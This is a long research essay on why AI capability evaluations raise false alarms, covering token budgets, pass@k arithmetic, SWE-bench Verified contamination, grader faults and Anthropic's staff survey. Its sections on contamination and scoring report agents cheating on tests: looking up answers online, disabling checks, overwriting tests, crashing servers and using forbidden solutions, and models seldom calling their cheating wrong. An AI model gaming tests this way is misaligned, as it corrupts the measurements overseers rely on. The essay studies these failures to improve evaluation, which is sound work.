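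The team treats any change in an agent's resources as a new major version and reruns all the trials, so that old and new scores do not mix. It had reason to be strict, because in September 2025 Terminal-Bench (2025) asked the developers of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit their scores with the correct time limits. OB-1 ranked first again, but wrong time limits could still matter for a capability threshold, which depends on the score rather than the rank.

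### Prompts, tools and token budgets

Other parts of elicitation vary at least as much as computing limits. Under the benchmark's limits, Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.6% with the harness that Gupta and colleagues built, compared with the 47.6% that Google had published. With the same harness and limits, Opus 4.6 scored 73.9%, compared with Anthropic's 65.4%, even though Anthropic had let tasks use up to three times their specified computing resources.

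No single prompt was best for all models. Giving Claude models a numerical target, such as "make 50+ tool calls", led them to test their assumptions on the computer instead of reasoning at length. With the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached the target. Grok 4.20 also did badly with a single tool for viewing and editing files, but improved when the researchers split it into several simple tools. A tester who uses one standard setup for every model, for fairness, will therefore underestimate what some of them can do.

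Refusals have the same effect, because a model that declines a hacking task fails it whatever its ability. Refusals account for many of the errors that remain in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and its maintainers dropped two tasks because of them. Whether a tester should remove refusals, for example by retraining the model to comply, depends on who the attacker is. Someone who has stolen the model can remove refusals too, while a member of the public has to get past the developer's safeguards. A high score with refusals removed may therefore be a false alarm about the public even if it is right about the thief.

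Token budgets have the largest measured effects. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and testers cap them to control costs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested recent models on private hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reported that the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

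AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as an 80% time horizon for hacking tasks. For the strongest models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so the token budget would determine whether they crossed an eight-hour threshold. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The effect of a larger token budget varies. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), most of whose authors work at AISI, found that raising the budget on Terminal-Bench from 7.3 million tokens to 10 million added only 1.3 points. AISI's summary reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks, but that is measured from a budget of 1 million tokens. On a set of medical questions, every model's performance had leveled off within the usual budget.

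### Ten attempts at a 10% chance

If a model succeeds with probability p at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of success per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Gekker and colleagues' example of a threshold, a 10% chance of writing harmful code that spreads through a network, is therefore quite high if the attacker gets ten tries. A model needs only a 6.7% chance per attempt to have a 50% chance of at least one success in ten.

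The formula applies to one task at a time, and using a benchmark's average score in it gives answers that are too high. If a model passes 10% of attempts because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, ten attempts per task will still yield 10%. Real results show a lot of this consistency. On Deep-SWE, a set of 113 coding tasks, Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra passed 77.7% of attempts. At that average, the formula gives 95% for two attempts, but the measured figure was 81.9%. The usual method is to run each task n times, count the c passes, compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) for each task, and then average over tasks. Researchers call the result pass@k.

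Even a correct pass@k applies only to an attacker who can try again and can tell when an attempt has worked. Hackers often can do both, because they can rehearse on a private copy of the target and it is usually clear whether a program has broken in. Retrying is also cheap. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which comes to about $100 per success at a 10% success rate.

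It is much less fair when the attacker cannot check the result. A novice with ten recipes for a pathogen, one of them correct, may need months in a laboratory to find out which one it is. Or the attacker may have a check that is sometimes wrong. Suppose 90% of correct results and 10% of incorrect ones pass the check, and the attacker acts on the first result that passes. If the model is right 10% of the time, half of the results that pass will be wrong, for the same reason that monitors of rare events have low precision. In other cases, a failed attempt alerts the defender. The table shows what the same 10% success rate means for different attackers.

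| Attacker's situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 10% |
| Ten attempts, recognizes a success | 65% |
| Ten attempts, uses an imperfect check | 43% |
| Ten attempts, each failure has a 50% chance of ending the attack | 18% |
| Ten attempts, has to pick one result at random | 10% |

If the threshold is a 50% chance of success, only the attacker in the second row crosses it. An alarm based on pass@10 would be a false positive for all the others.

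McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps models to know whether an answer is correct. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and the researchers either told them whether each one was correct or said only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Even the gain without feedback reflects lenient scoring, which counts a task as solved if any submission was correct, including ones the model later abandoned. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered results on most of the benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the gains were 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without, and the effect of feedback on eventual success was not statistically significant, likely because an agent with a computer can test much of its own work.

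A tester can use the same number of tokens for several short attempts or one long one. On Terminal-Bench, ten runs of 1 million tokens solved 72.0% of tasks at least once, compared with 65.7% for a single run of 10 million. But Opus 4.6 did better with the single long run, as did three of the newest models on a set of hard mathematics problems. To find the most that a model can achieve with a given token budget, a tester has to try both.

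### Choosing the best setup

Testers who try several prompts or harnesses on the same tasks and report the highest score will usually overstate the model's ability, because the highest score tends to be partly luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks. Scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, even though nothing had changed between runs. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even when they used the setting that makes a model's output as repeatable as possible.

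Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks instead of 500. If its tasks are about as unpredictable, a standard deviation of 1.5 points becomes about 3.6. When m setups are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score exceeds the true one by an average of 0.56 standard deviations for m = 2, 1.16 for m = 5 and 1.54 for m = 10. Reporting the best of five setups would then add about 4 points to the score, and the best of ten about 5.5. Running each setup several times and averaging its scores reduces this bias. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) reports averages for Terminal-Bench, but also a "Max Accuracy", the higher result from two batches of runs, which has this bias.

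If one harness really makes a model 10 points better, the higher score is the right one, because an attacker can use that harness too. A tester can separate real gains from luck by choosing the setup on some tasks and measuring it on others. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) did this with Terminal-Bench, using 36 tasks to improve an agent and the other 53 to test it. With 53 tasks instead of 89, sampling intervals are about 30% wider, so a developer that waits for the interval's lower bound to cross its threshold will miss more cases where the model's true score has crossed it.

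### Which attacker, and with what budget

Many evaluators worry more about the opposite error, that a weak setup will hide a real danger, and the evidence for this is strong. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks more reliably, so a fixed small budget increasingly understates what newer models can do. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. When the larger budget costs about $10, almost any serious attacker could afford it. For hacking, then, the 14-hour horizon is a better guide to the danger than the 2-hour one, and a developer that relied on the smaller budget would probably miss a real threshold crossing.

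Generous tests also let testers estimate results under tighter limits afterward. From runs of 50 million tokens, they can count how many had succeeded by 2.5 million, or estimate what an attacker with three attempts would achieve. These estimates are only approximate, since an agent that knows it has little time may work differently. Testers can't do the reverse with runs that stopped at 2.5 million tokens, so it makes sense to test with strong elicitation first and then ask whether the result holds for the attacker in question.

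That second step prevents false positives, and it requires specifying the attacker. Gekker and colleagues consider software developers who work at critical infrastructure and attack it from inside. These people already know the target, so help with scouting it from outside would not make them much more dangerous, and a high score on that skill should not set off an alarm. An outsider would need that help, so the same score can be a true positive for an outside attack.

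The developer also has to choose the attacker and the budget before it sees the results. If it picks them afterward, the curves from AISI offer a horizon on either side of an eight-hour threshold, and the developer can have whichever verdict it prefers. A usable protocol would state in advance:

- who the attacker is, including skills, money and whether they have the model itself or only access through the developer's safeguards;
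- the harness, prompts and tools, including internet access;
- the limits on tokens, time, processors and memory;
- how many attempts the attacker gets, what a failure costs, and how they learn that one has worked;
- which tasks the testers may use for tuning and which ones count.

It should also specify how crashed runs are counted. Buchanan and colleagues exclude infrastructure errors, which made up roughly 27% of the trials, from their analysis of why agents fail. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the model, whatever its cause. If 27% of runs crash and a model passes 60% of the rest, it scores 60% when crashes are excluded and 44% when they count as failures. That 16-point difference is larger than the one made by removing the time and memory limits for any of the 13 models.

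Safety frameworks do not always relate their test setups to what likely attackers would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 50% on this point. The developer's policy lists prompts, further training and tools as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but does not connect them to likely attackers. If a test without that connection sets off an alarm, people can agree on the score and still disagree about whether the alarm was false.

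## Contamination: SWE-bench Verified and agents that look up answers

A test with sensible limits and a realistic attacker can still raise a false alarm if the model has access to the answers. Researchers call this contamination. The model may remember answers from its training data, or an agent may find them during the test, for example on a website. In both cases the model passes tasks without using the ability they are supposed to measure.

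### What leaked tasks do to a score

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks whose answers it has never seen, and the answers to 20% of a test have leaked. If it passes every leaked task, its score is

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 100% = 52%

It crosses a 50% threshold even though its real ability is 40%. If a share λ of the tasks has leaked, and the pass rate is p on clean tasks and q on leaked ones, the score exceeds p by λ(q − p). The table assumes that q is 100%.

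| Pass rate on clean tasks | Score if 20% of tasks leaked | Leaked share needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 38% |
| 30% | 44% | 29% |
| 40% | 52% | 17% |
| 45% | 56% | 9% |

Strong models gain less from leaked tasks because they would have passed most of them anyway. A model that solves 90% of clean tasks gains only two points.

Adding tasks doesn't help if the same share of the new ones has leaked. With 5,000 tasks, the 95% interval around 52% would run from about 51% to 53%. Even a developer that waits for the lower bound to clear the threshold would raise this false alarm.

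### Evidence from SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as a bug report or request that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model gets that text and the code as it was before the fix, and has to resolve the issue by changing the code. It passes if hidden tests that failed on the old code now pass and tests that passed before still do.

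OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 candidate tasks. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI dropped any that even one of them considered seriously flawed. The company used the benchmark as one of several measures of its "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, so an inflated score could have contributed to a false finding that a model had reached that level. OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

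In February 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Part of the reason was an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaws they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks to have serious flaws. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentions, such as a function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description leaves out, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

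Flaws like these make a model look less capable, which is the opposite of a false alarm. They also help expose leaks, because a model is unlikely to guess a name that the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it.

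OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to vary its approach. A second model graded how much task-specific information each reply contained, and a third check made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so from little more than a task's identifier. This is convincing evidence that the models had seen those tasks in training. But OpenAI published only examples, not how often this happened, and 15 turns of questioning can draw out details that a model would not recall while fixing a bug.

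Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how often models recall tasks. They revealed each problem statement to a model piece by piece, and human experts judged whether its replies contained details it had not yet been given. Every model tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. Some of this apparent recall may be good guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on this benchmark, but also up to 53% on projects outside it.

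By the audit's count, about 82 of the 500 tasks were seriously flawed, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. That leaves about 30 failures, so the model must have passed more than 50 of the flawed tasks. Either it was very good at inferring what the tests required, or the audit counted some sound tasks as flawed, or the model had memorized some of the answers.

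### How much of the score is memory

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) removed the tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen. They gave the model the beginnings of distinctive code snippets from a project and counted how many it completed exactly. If a model could complete 10% of such snippets by luck, it would have about a 0.04% chance of completing eight or more out of 20, so a score that high would be strong evidence that the project was in the training data. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code just before the model's training cutoff.

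For most of the top ten entries on the benchmark's leaderboard, this left only 174 of the 500 tasks. Overall scores fell by 5% to 12% of their original values. The top entry dropped from 78.8% to 74.7%, partly because a larger share of the remaining tasks were hard. Its original pass rates at each difficulty level would give 76.3% on the new mix, so the harder mix accounts for more than half of the drop. Wu and colleagues emphasize drops of over 20% on tasks that take a person one to four hours, but at most 25 such tasks were left, so these drops amount to two or three tasks per entry.

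They also found that the overall drop shrank from 42.5% for a 2023 model to 5.2% for a 2025 model, and they credit newer models with generalizing better. That is probably right, but the smaller drop doesn't mean that newer models remember less. The λ(q − p) that a leak adds to the score shrinks as p rises, even if the model has memorized just as many answers.

Anthropic tried a different filter on Mythos Preview. An AI auditor compared each of the model's proposed fixes with the original fix and estimated the probability that the model had memorized the original, discounting similarities that any competent programmer would produce. At Anthropic's reference setting, the filter removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, narrowed by at most 3.5 points on any version. Anthropic concluded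 that memorization does not explain the improvement.

That conclusion seems sound for one model's lead over the other, but leaks, like METR's unusually easy tasks, can inflate both models' scores without changing the gap between them. These studies suggest that recent models' scores are inflated by a few points, which matters only if a score is already close to the threshold.

### Agents that find the answer during the test

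An agent with internet access may be able to look up answers instead of remembering them. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on a search of the center's old test records for cheating. They count a run as cheating if the agent exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers implemented it. The agent's intentions don't matter, because the measurement is wrong either way.

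CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the search. Three AI reviewers read each transcript along with the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known tricks with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each reviewer rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People checked every case in which cheating had succeeded.

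| Test | What the agents did | Share of runs that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking puzzles | Found walkthroughs or the secret solution string online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code that contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code that only satisfied the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks on known software flaws | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

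Only the first two rows show contamination. In the others, the agents exploited the scoring. All the rates are lower bounds, because the reviewers may have missed some cases.

They are also averages over several models, which hides how concentrated the lookups were in a few of them. On Cybench, CAISI found four successful lookups, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, and none by the older or weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 made both successful lookups. Counting those two passes as failures would lower its score by 0.4 points. The same correction would lower o4-mini's score by one point, because it gamed the tests on five tasks. On CVE-Bench, the average correction would be almost five points, enough to change the result in a close case.

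Blocking the source of the answers can have a larger effect. CAISI's *Background* to the findings cites the testing company Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

Unsuccessful attempts to cheat are much more common than successful ones. Every model that CAISI ran on Cybench tried to guess a solution string at least once, and none succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the British institute checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests, often by searching for solutions online. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate at 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and knows of no successful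 cheating in the published results. METR's recount of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs showed that cheating can have a larger effect.

### Remedies and how they fail

Writing new tasks and keeping them private is the best protection against memorization, but it is expensive, so private test sets tend to be small and their results uncertain. Outsiders also cannot check them for faults. Rewording a task is not enough if its solution is public. Experts rewrote the problem statements for *SWE Atlas* (2026), but the reference code was already public. *SWE Atlas* compared successful solutions with that code and found no sign of verbatim copying. However, Wu and colleagues point out that a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently, and that a model that has never seen the fix can write nearly the same code.

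Keeping tasks private doesn't fix bad scoring either. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench was not public and included private tasks, yet it had the highest rate of cheating. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a less contaminated replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

Date splits use only tasks that appeared after a model's training data ends. Developers don't always publish that date, and Wu and colleagues had to assume it was three months before release for some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified in Chen and colleagues' experiment but only 17.3% of 110 newer tasks. Newer tasks may also differ in difficulty, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Even when a task is recent, an agent with web access can still find a solution posted online.

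Testing models on altered versions of known problems avoids having to compare scores on different tasks. Chen and colleagues renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what the programs did, and they also reworded the problem descriptions. With all the changes combined, the scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming caused most of the drop, while rewording had almost no effect.

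The altered tasks might just be harder. One renaming turned "Query" into "Ledger", which removes a hint that would help even a programmer new to the project. In one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37. The limit was 250, so some agents may have run out of actions. To check whether difficulty explained the lower scores, Chen and colleagues made the same changes to the 110 newer tasks, which GPT-5.4-mini could not have memorized. Its score on those tasks stayed at 17.3%, while its score on the old tasks fell by 11.2 points. By this comparison, familiarity accounts for the whole drop.

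The control is sensible, but it is a weak test because GPT-5.4-mini passed only 19 of the newer tasks. If the changes had reduced its passes by the same proportion as on the old tasks, it would have lost four or five, which is too few to detect reliably with 110 tasks. The number of actions is better evidence, since it rose by 76% on the old tasks and only 8% on the new. Even so, part of what the model lost may have been general knowledge of Django, a real skill that would also help an attacker.

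Altered questions can also be easier than the originals. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test on reading scientific charts, in its training data. It rewrote 100 of them so that the answers changed, and Mythos Preview and two competitors' models did better on the new versions. Anthropic reasonably took this as a sign that memorization had contributed little, though slightly easier questions would also have raised scores. It left out another test, MMMU-Pro, because it could not write enough equivalent questions.

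Blocking the internet stops most lookups, but an answer may already be inside the test environment. Some agents found a Cybench solution string in a configuration file, and others found SWE-bench fixes in a project's version history. A complete block also removes documentation and tools that a real hacker would use. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets agents install software and visit approved sites during hacking tests, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

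Transcript review can catch an agent looking up an answer but not remembering one, since remembering leaves no action to flag. Asking the model is no substitute, because AISI found that models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. CAISI's reviewers mistakenly flagged legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles until CAISI gave them the intended solutions. Clearer task rules also reduced false flags.

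Discarding suspicious tasks can hide a real threshold crossing. Only a working fix can look copied, so the clean tasks discarded by mistake are all ones the model solved. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have leaked and a model solves 44 of the other 80, or 55%. If a filter removes all 20 leaked tasks and a fifth of the model's legitimate passes, the model is left with about 35 passes out of 71, or 49%, and misses a 50% threshold that it should have crossed. Rerunning the suspicious tasks offline or in altered form is slower but avoids this bias.

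### When the attacker could look it up too

Looking up an answer is a real ability, and attackers also have the internet. A lookup should count only if the answer would also be available in the situation the threshold covers.

Agents can look up Cybench walkthroughs because contestants published them after the competitions ended, but a criminal breaking into a company will not find a walkthrough of that company's network. A high Cybench score that comes from such lookups would be a false alarm. If the concern is an agent that can do new engineering work by itself, a high SWE-bench Verified score that comes from remembered fixes would also be a false alarm. New engineering work includes bugs that nobody has solved, and those have no published fix to remember.

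Known software flaws are a harder case because real attackers download published exploits and use them on servers whose owners have not installed the fix. CAISI's revised rules for CVE-Bench allow agents to inspect the target's source code but not to look up exploits or detailed analyses of the flaw. This restriction makes sense if the test is a proxy for attacks on flaws that have no public exploit. But if the threshold is about attacks on unpatched servers, an agent that finds and runs a published exploit has shown the dangerous ability, and failing it would be a false negative.

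A model that has memorized a laboratory protocol can pass it on to a novice, and this is no less dangerous than if the model had worked the protocol out itself. The model adds less if the novice could have found the protocol with an ordinary search. But a model that has memorized the answers to a multiple-choice test on laboratory work may not help with anything else.

Testers can allow legitimate research while excluding posted answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that reveal which benchmark a question comes from, pages that contain the material behind the question, and pages that give the question with its answer. A pass that relies on the last kind is clearly invalid, but one that relies on source material may still count, because an attacker might well have that material too. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview web search and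 other tools on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked sites known to discuss the test and marked answers taken from such sources as wrong. The score still rose from 56.8% to 64.7%, and these controls make the gain much more likely to carry over to questions whose answers nobody has posted.

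## Scoring errors: faulty benchmark checks and a staff survey

A model that has never seen the answers can still get credit for failed work, because graders make mistakes. The grader may be a test program, an AI model or a person, and a mistake by any of them can raise a false alarm or hide a real danger.

### An audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reviewed 17 popular benchmarks for AI agents. They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from this review, faults that others had reported and their own experience, then applied it to ten of the benchmarks. Part of the checklist covers the tasks, which an agent should be able to complete only if it has the ability being tested. Another part covers the grader, which should pass an agent's work only if the work succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks had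 faults in their tasks, and seven had faults in their grading. The developers of eight of the ten had not acknowledged weaknesses in the design.

The simplest fault was in τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The grader counts a refusal as successful if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that sends only empty replies never changes the database, so it passes all the impossible requests, which make up 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that tried to help the customers scored 35%.

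| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent passes impossible requests by doing nothing | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer, programming jobs | An agent can overwrite the tests with ones that always pass | Up to 100% with no job done |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
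| WebArena, tasks on websites | Loose text matching and an unvalidated AI judge | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are the most an agent could gain by doing nothing or by tampering, and an agent working normally would gain less. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from the work of real agents, so they better show how wrong published scores were. Even a small fault can matter when scores are close. On SWE-bench Verified, earlier researchers found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect fixes, and correcting this changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard.

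For dangerous capabilities, the most relevant case is CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known flaws in web software. In one type of attack, a hacker works out what a database contains by sending queries that make it pause if a guess is right, then timing the replies. The grader looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This inflated scores by 32.5%. Another check was meant to detect whether the agent had made the target contact a forbidden server, but agents could contact the server themselves. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents kept passing this check, and success rates fell by 10% after they closed the shortcut. A developer whose hacking threshold fell between the true and inflated scores would have had a false alarm.

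Repairs since then have been uneven. The OSWorld team released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, which Anthropic used to test Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model leaves out the airline part of τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench, because its maintainers had not yet addressed policy loopholes Anthropic had reported. Newer tests have faults too, such as the broken tasks OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench still gave credit to agents that merely crashed the server.

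### How grading errors add up

The effect of a faulty grader depends on how often it makes each kind of mistake:

observed score = true score × share of correct work credited + (1 − true score) × share of failed work credited

Suppose a model's true score is 40%, and the grader credits 95% of correct work and 20% of failed work. The observed score is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 50%, enough to reach a 50% threshold. About a quarter of the credited work actually failed. As with leaked answers, a longer test would make the tester more certain of the score without correcting the error.

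The same grader treats weak and strong models differently:

| True score | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 95% |

A weak model produces a lot of failed work that the grader can credit by mistake, which inflates its score. A strong model produces little failed work, so the grader lowers its score more by rejecting correct work than it raises it by crediting failures. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a score of 80%. Thresholds below 80% will tend to produce false alarms, and those above it misses.

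When a model scores close to a threshold, a small grading error can change which side it falls on. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks that Anthropic uses, just below the threshold of 22.5. If the tests rejected 6% of correct fixes and passed no bad ones, the true average would be about 22.6. That error rate is plausible, since OpenAI's audit found many hard tasks whose tests required details missing from the task description. Any bad fixes that passed would have inflated the score instead. Crossing the threshold would have changed little, because it marks an early checkpoint whose requirements Anthropic had already met.

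### Correcting a score by hand

If testers know the grader's error rates, they can work backward:

true score = (observed score − share of failed work credited) / (share of correct work credited − share of failed work credited)

In the example, this gives (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 40%. Error rates measured on an older model may be wrong for a newer one that is better at finding shortcuts, so it is safer to measure them by checking a random sample of the new model's work.

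Suppose the grader passes 500 of 1,000 independent runs, and people check 100 of the passes and 100 of the failures. On average, they will find that 76 of the checked passes and 4 of the checked failures were correct. Since the grader passed half the runs, the corrected score is 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 4% = 40%. The 95% interval runs from about 35% to 45%, so the testers can conclude that the model is below the threshold. If they check only 20 of each, the interval runs from just under 30% to just over 50%, which is too wide to support that conclusion.

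Even this bad grader helps narrow the interval. If people scored 200 random runs without it, the interval would be about 33% to 47%, wider than if they split the same amount of checking between the grader's passes and failures. All these intervals assume that people make no scoring mistakes, and they would be wider if many runs were attempts at the same few tasks.

Testers who check only the passes, because those trigger the alarm, can miss a real threshold crossing. In the example, this check would remove the 12 points of false credit but would not restore the 2 points of correct work that the grader had rejected, so the corrected score would be 38%. This doesn't change the conclusion for a model whose true score is 40%, but a model with a true score of 52% would end up at 49.4%, below the threshold.

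### AI models as graders

Many agent tasks end in a written answer that no simple program can score, so testers often use an AI model as the judge. Zhu and colleagues recommend pilot experiments to measure a judge's accuracy, consistency, and agreement with people. WebArena's developers had not validated their judge. For tasks whose correct answer was "N/A", it accepted an empty reply, so an agent could again pass by doing nothing. This and the text-matching errors both contributed to the overestimate of 1.4% to 5.2%.

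AI judges can be much worse at harder tasks. For example, the strongest AI judge of agents' false reports of success did only slightly better than chance. Reviewers found 13% of the false reports with its help, and would have found about 10% by reading the same number of randomly chosen runs.

AI models can also help find faults in other graders. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a Claude model compare results across its tests of AI research ability. The comparison revealed grading failures, problems with the format of submissions, and repeated use of forbidden solutions by Opus 4.6 in two parts of a test on speeding up code. Anthropic had found the same behavior in the previous model, but only by reading transcripts.

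Anthropic did not think these problems changed the overall picture, partly because it runs each test 30 times and reports the highest score for most tests. This protects well against a grader that rejects correct work, since another run will probably pass, but it makes false credit more likely. If a grader passes only 1% of failed attempts, it has about a 26% chance of passing at least one of 30.

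Opus 4.6 also helped debug the software that tested it, because Anthropic's staff were short of time. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad intentions could use this access to influence its results, but found no sign that Opus 4.6 had done so. An ordinary mistake is more likely. If a model misunderstands a task in the same way when it attempts the task and when it repairs the grader, the grader will accept its wrong answers. A second opinion from the same model will probably not reveal the error, but checking a sample by hand could.

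### Sixteen members of staff

By early 2026, Anthropic could no longer rely on automated tests to show that its models were below its AI-research threshold, which it defined as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher". Opus 4.6 had exceeded most of the cutoffs Anthropic had set for ruling this out. It scored 0.613 on a set of small research tasks, where the cutoff was 0.6. In the code-speed test, it made a program 427 times faster, and a 300-fold speedup was supposed to represent 40 hours of expert work. These results did not show that the model had crossed the threshold.

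Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act as an agent) had a more than 50% chance of making Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

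Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would count as a crossing. It expected a model above the threshold to get "many", across most or all areas of its research, and it was unclear whether five out of 16 counted as many. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time Anthropic included people from general research and infrastructure. It recognized the drawback that people who have used a model less know less about what it can do.

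Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers. Several had also given answers that were hard to reconcile with the positive ones. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported that it had barely sped up their own work. According to the system card, each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, reported that none of the 16 thought the model had reached the threshold.

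That was not quite right. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question as intended, though it thought this person "was clearly answering something different". In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for counting a missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 people below 50% after follow-up and one who gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

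### Rechecking only one side

Following up on contradictory answers is reasonable and probably removed some false positives. But Anthropic chose whom to contact by which side of the line they were on. It contacted all five people above the line, although only several of them had contradicted themselves, and none of the 11 below it. The number of positive answers could therefore fall but not rise.

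Suppose a larger survey covers 160 employees, 40 of whom would say on reflection that a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Each employee has a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the wrong answer. On average, 56 people will give a positive answer, 24 of them by mistake, and 104 will give a negative answer, including 8 who believe the model could do the job. If the company talks only to the 56, it will correct the 24 false positives and report 32 believers instead of 40. To find the other 8, it would also have to talk to people who gave a negative answer.

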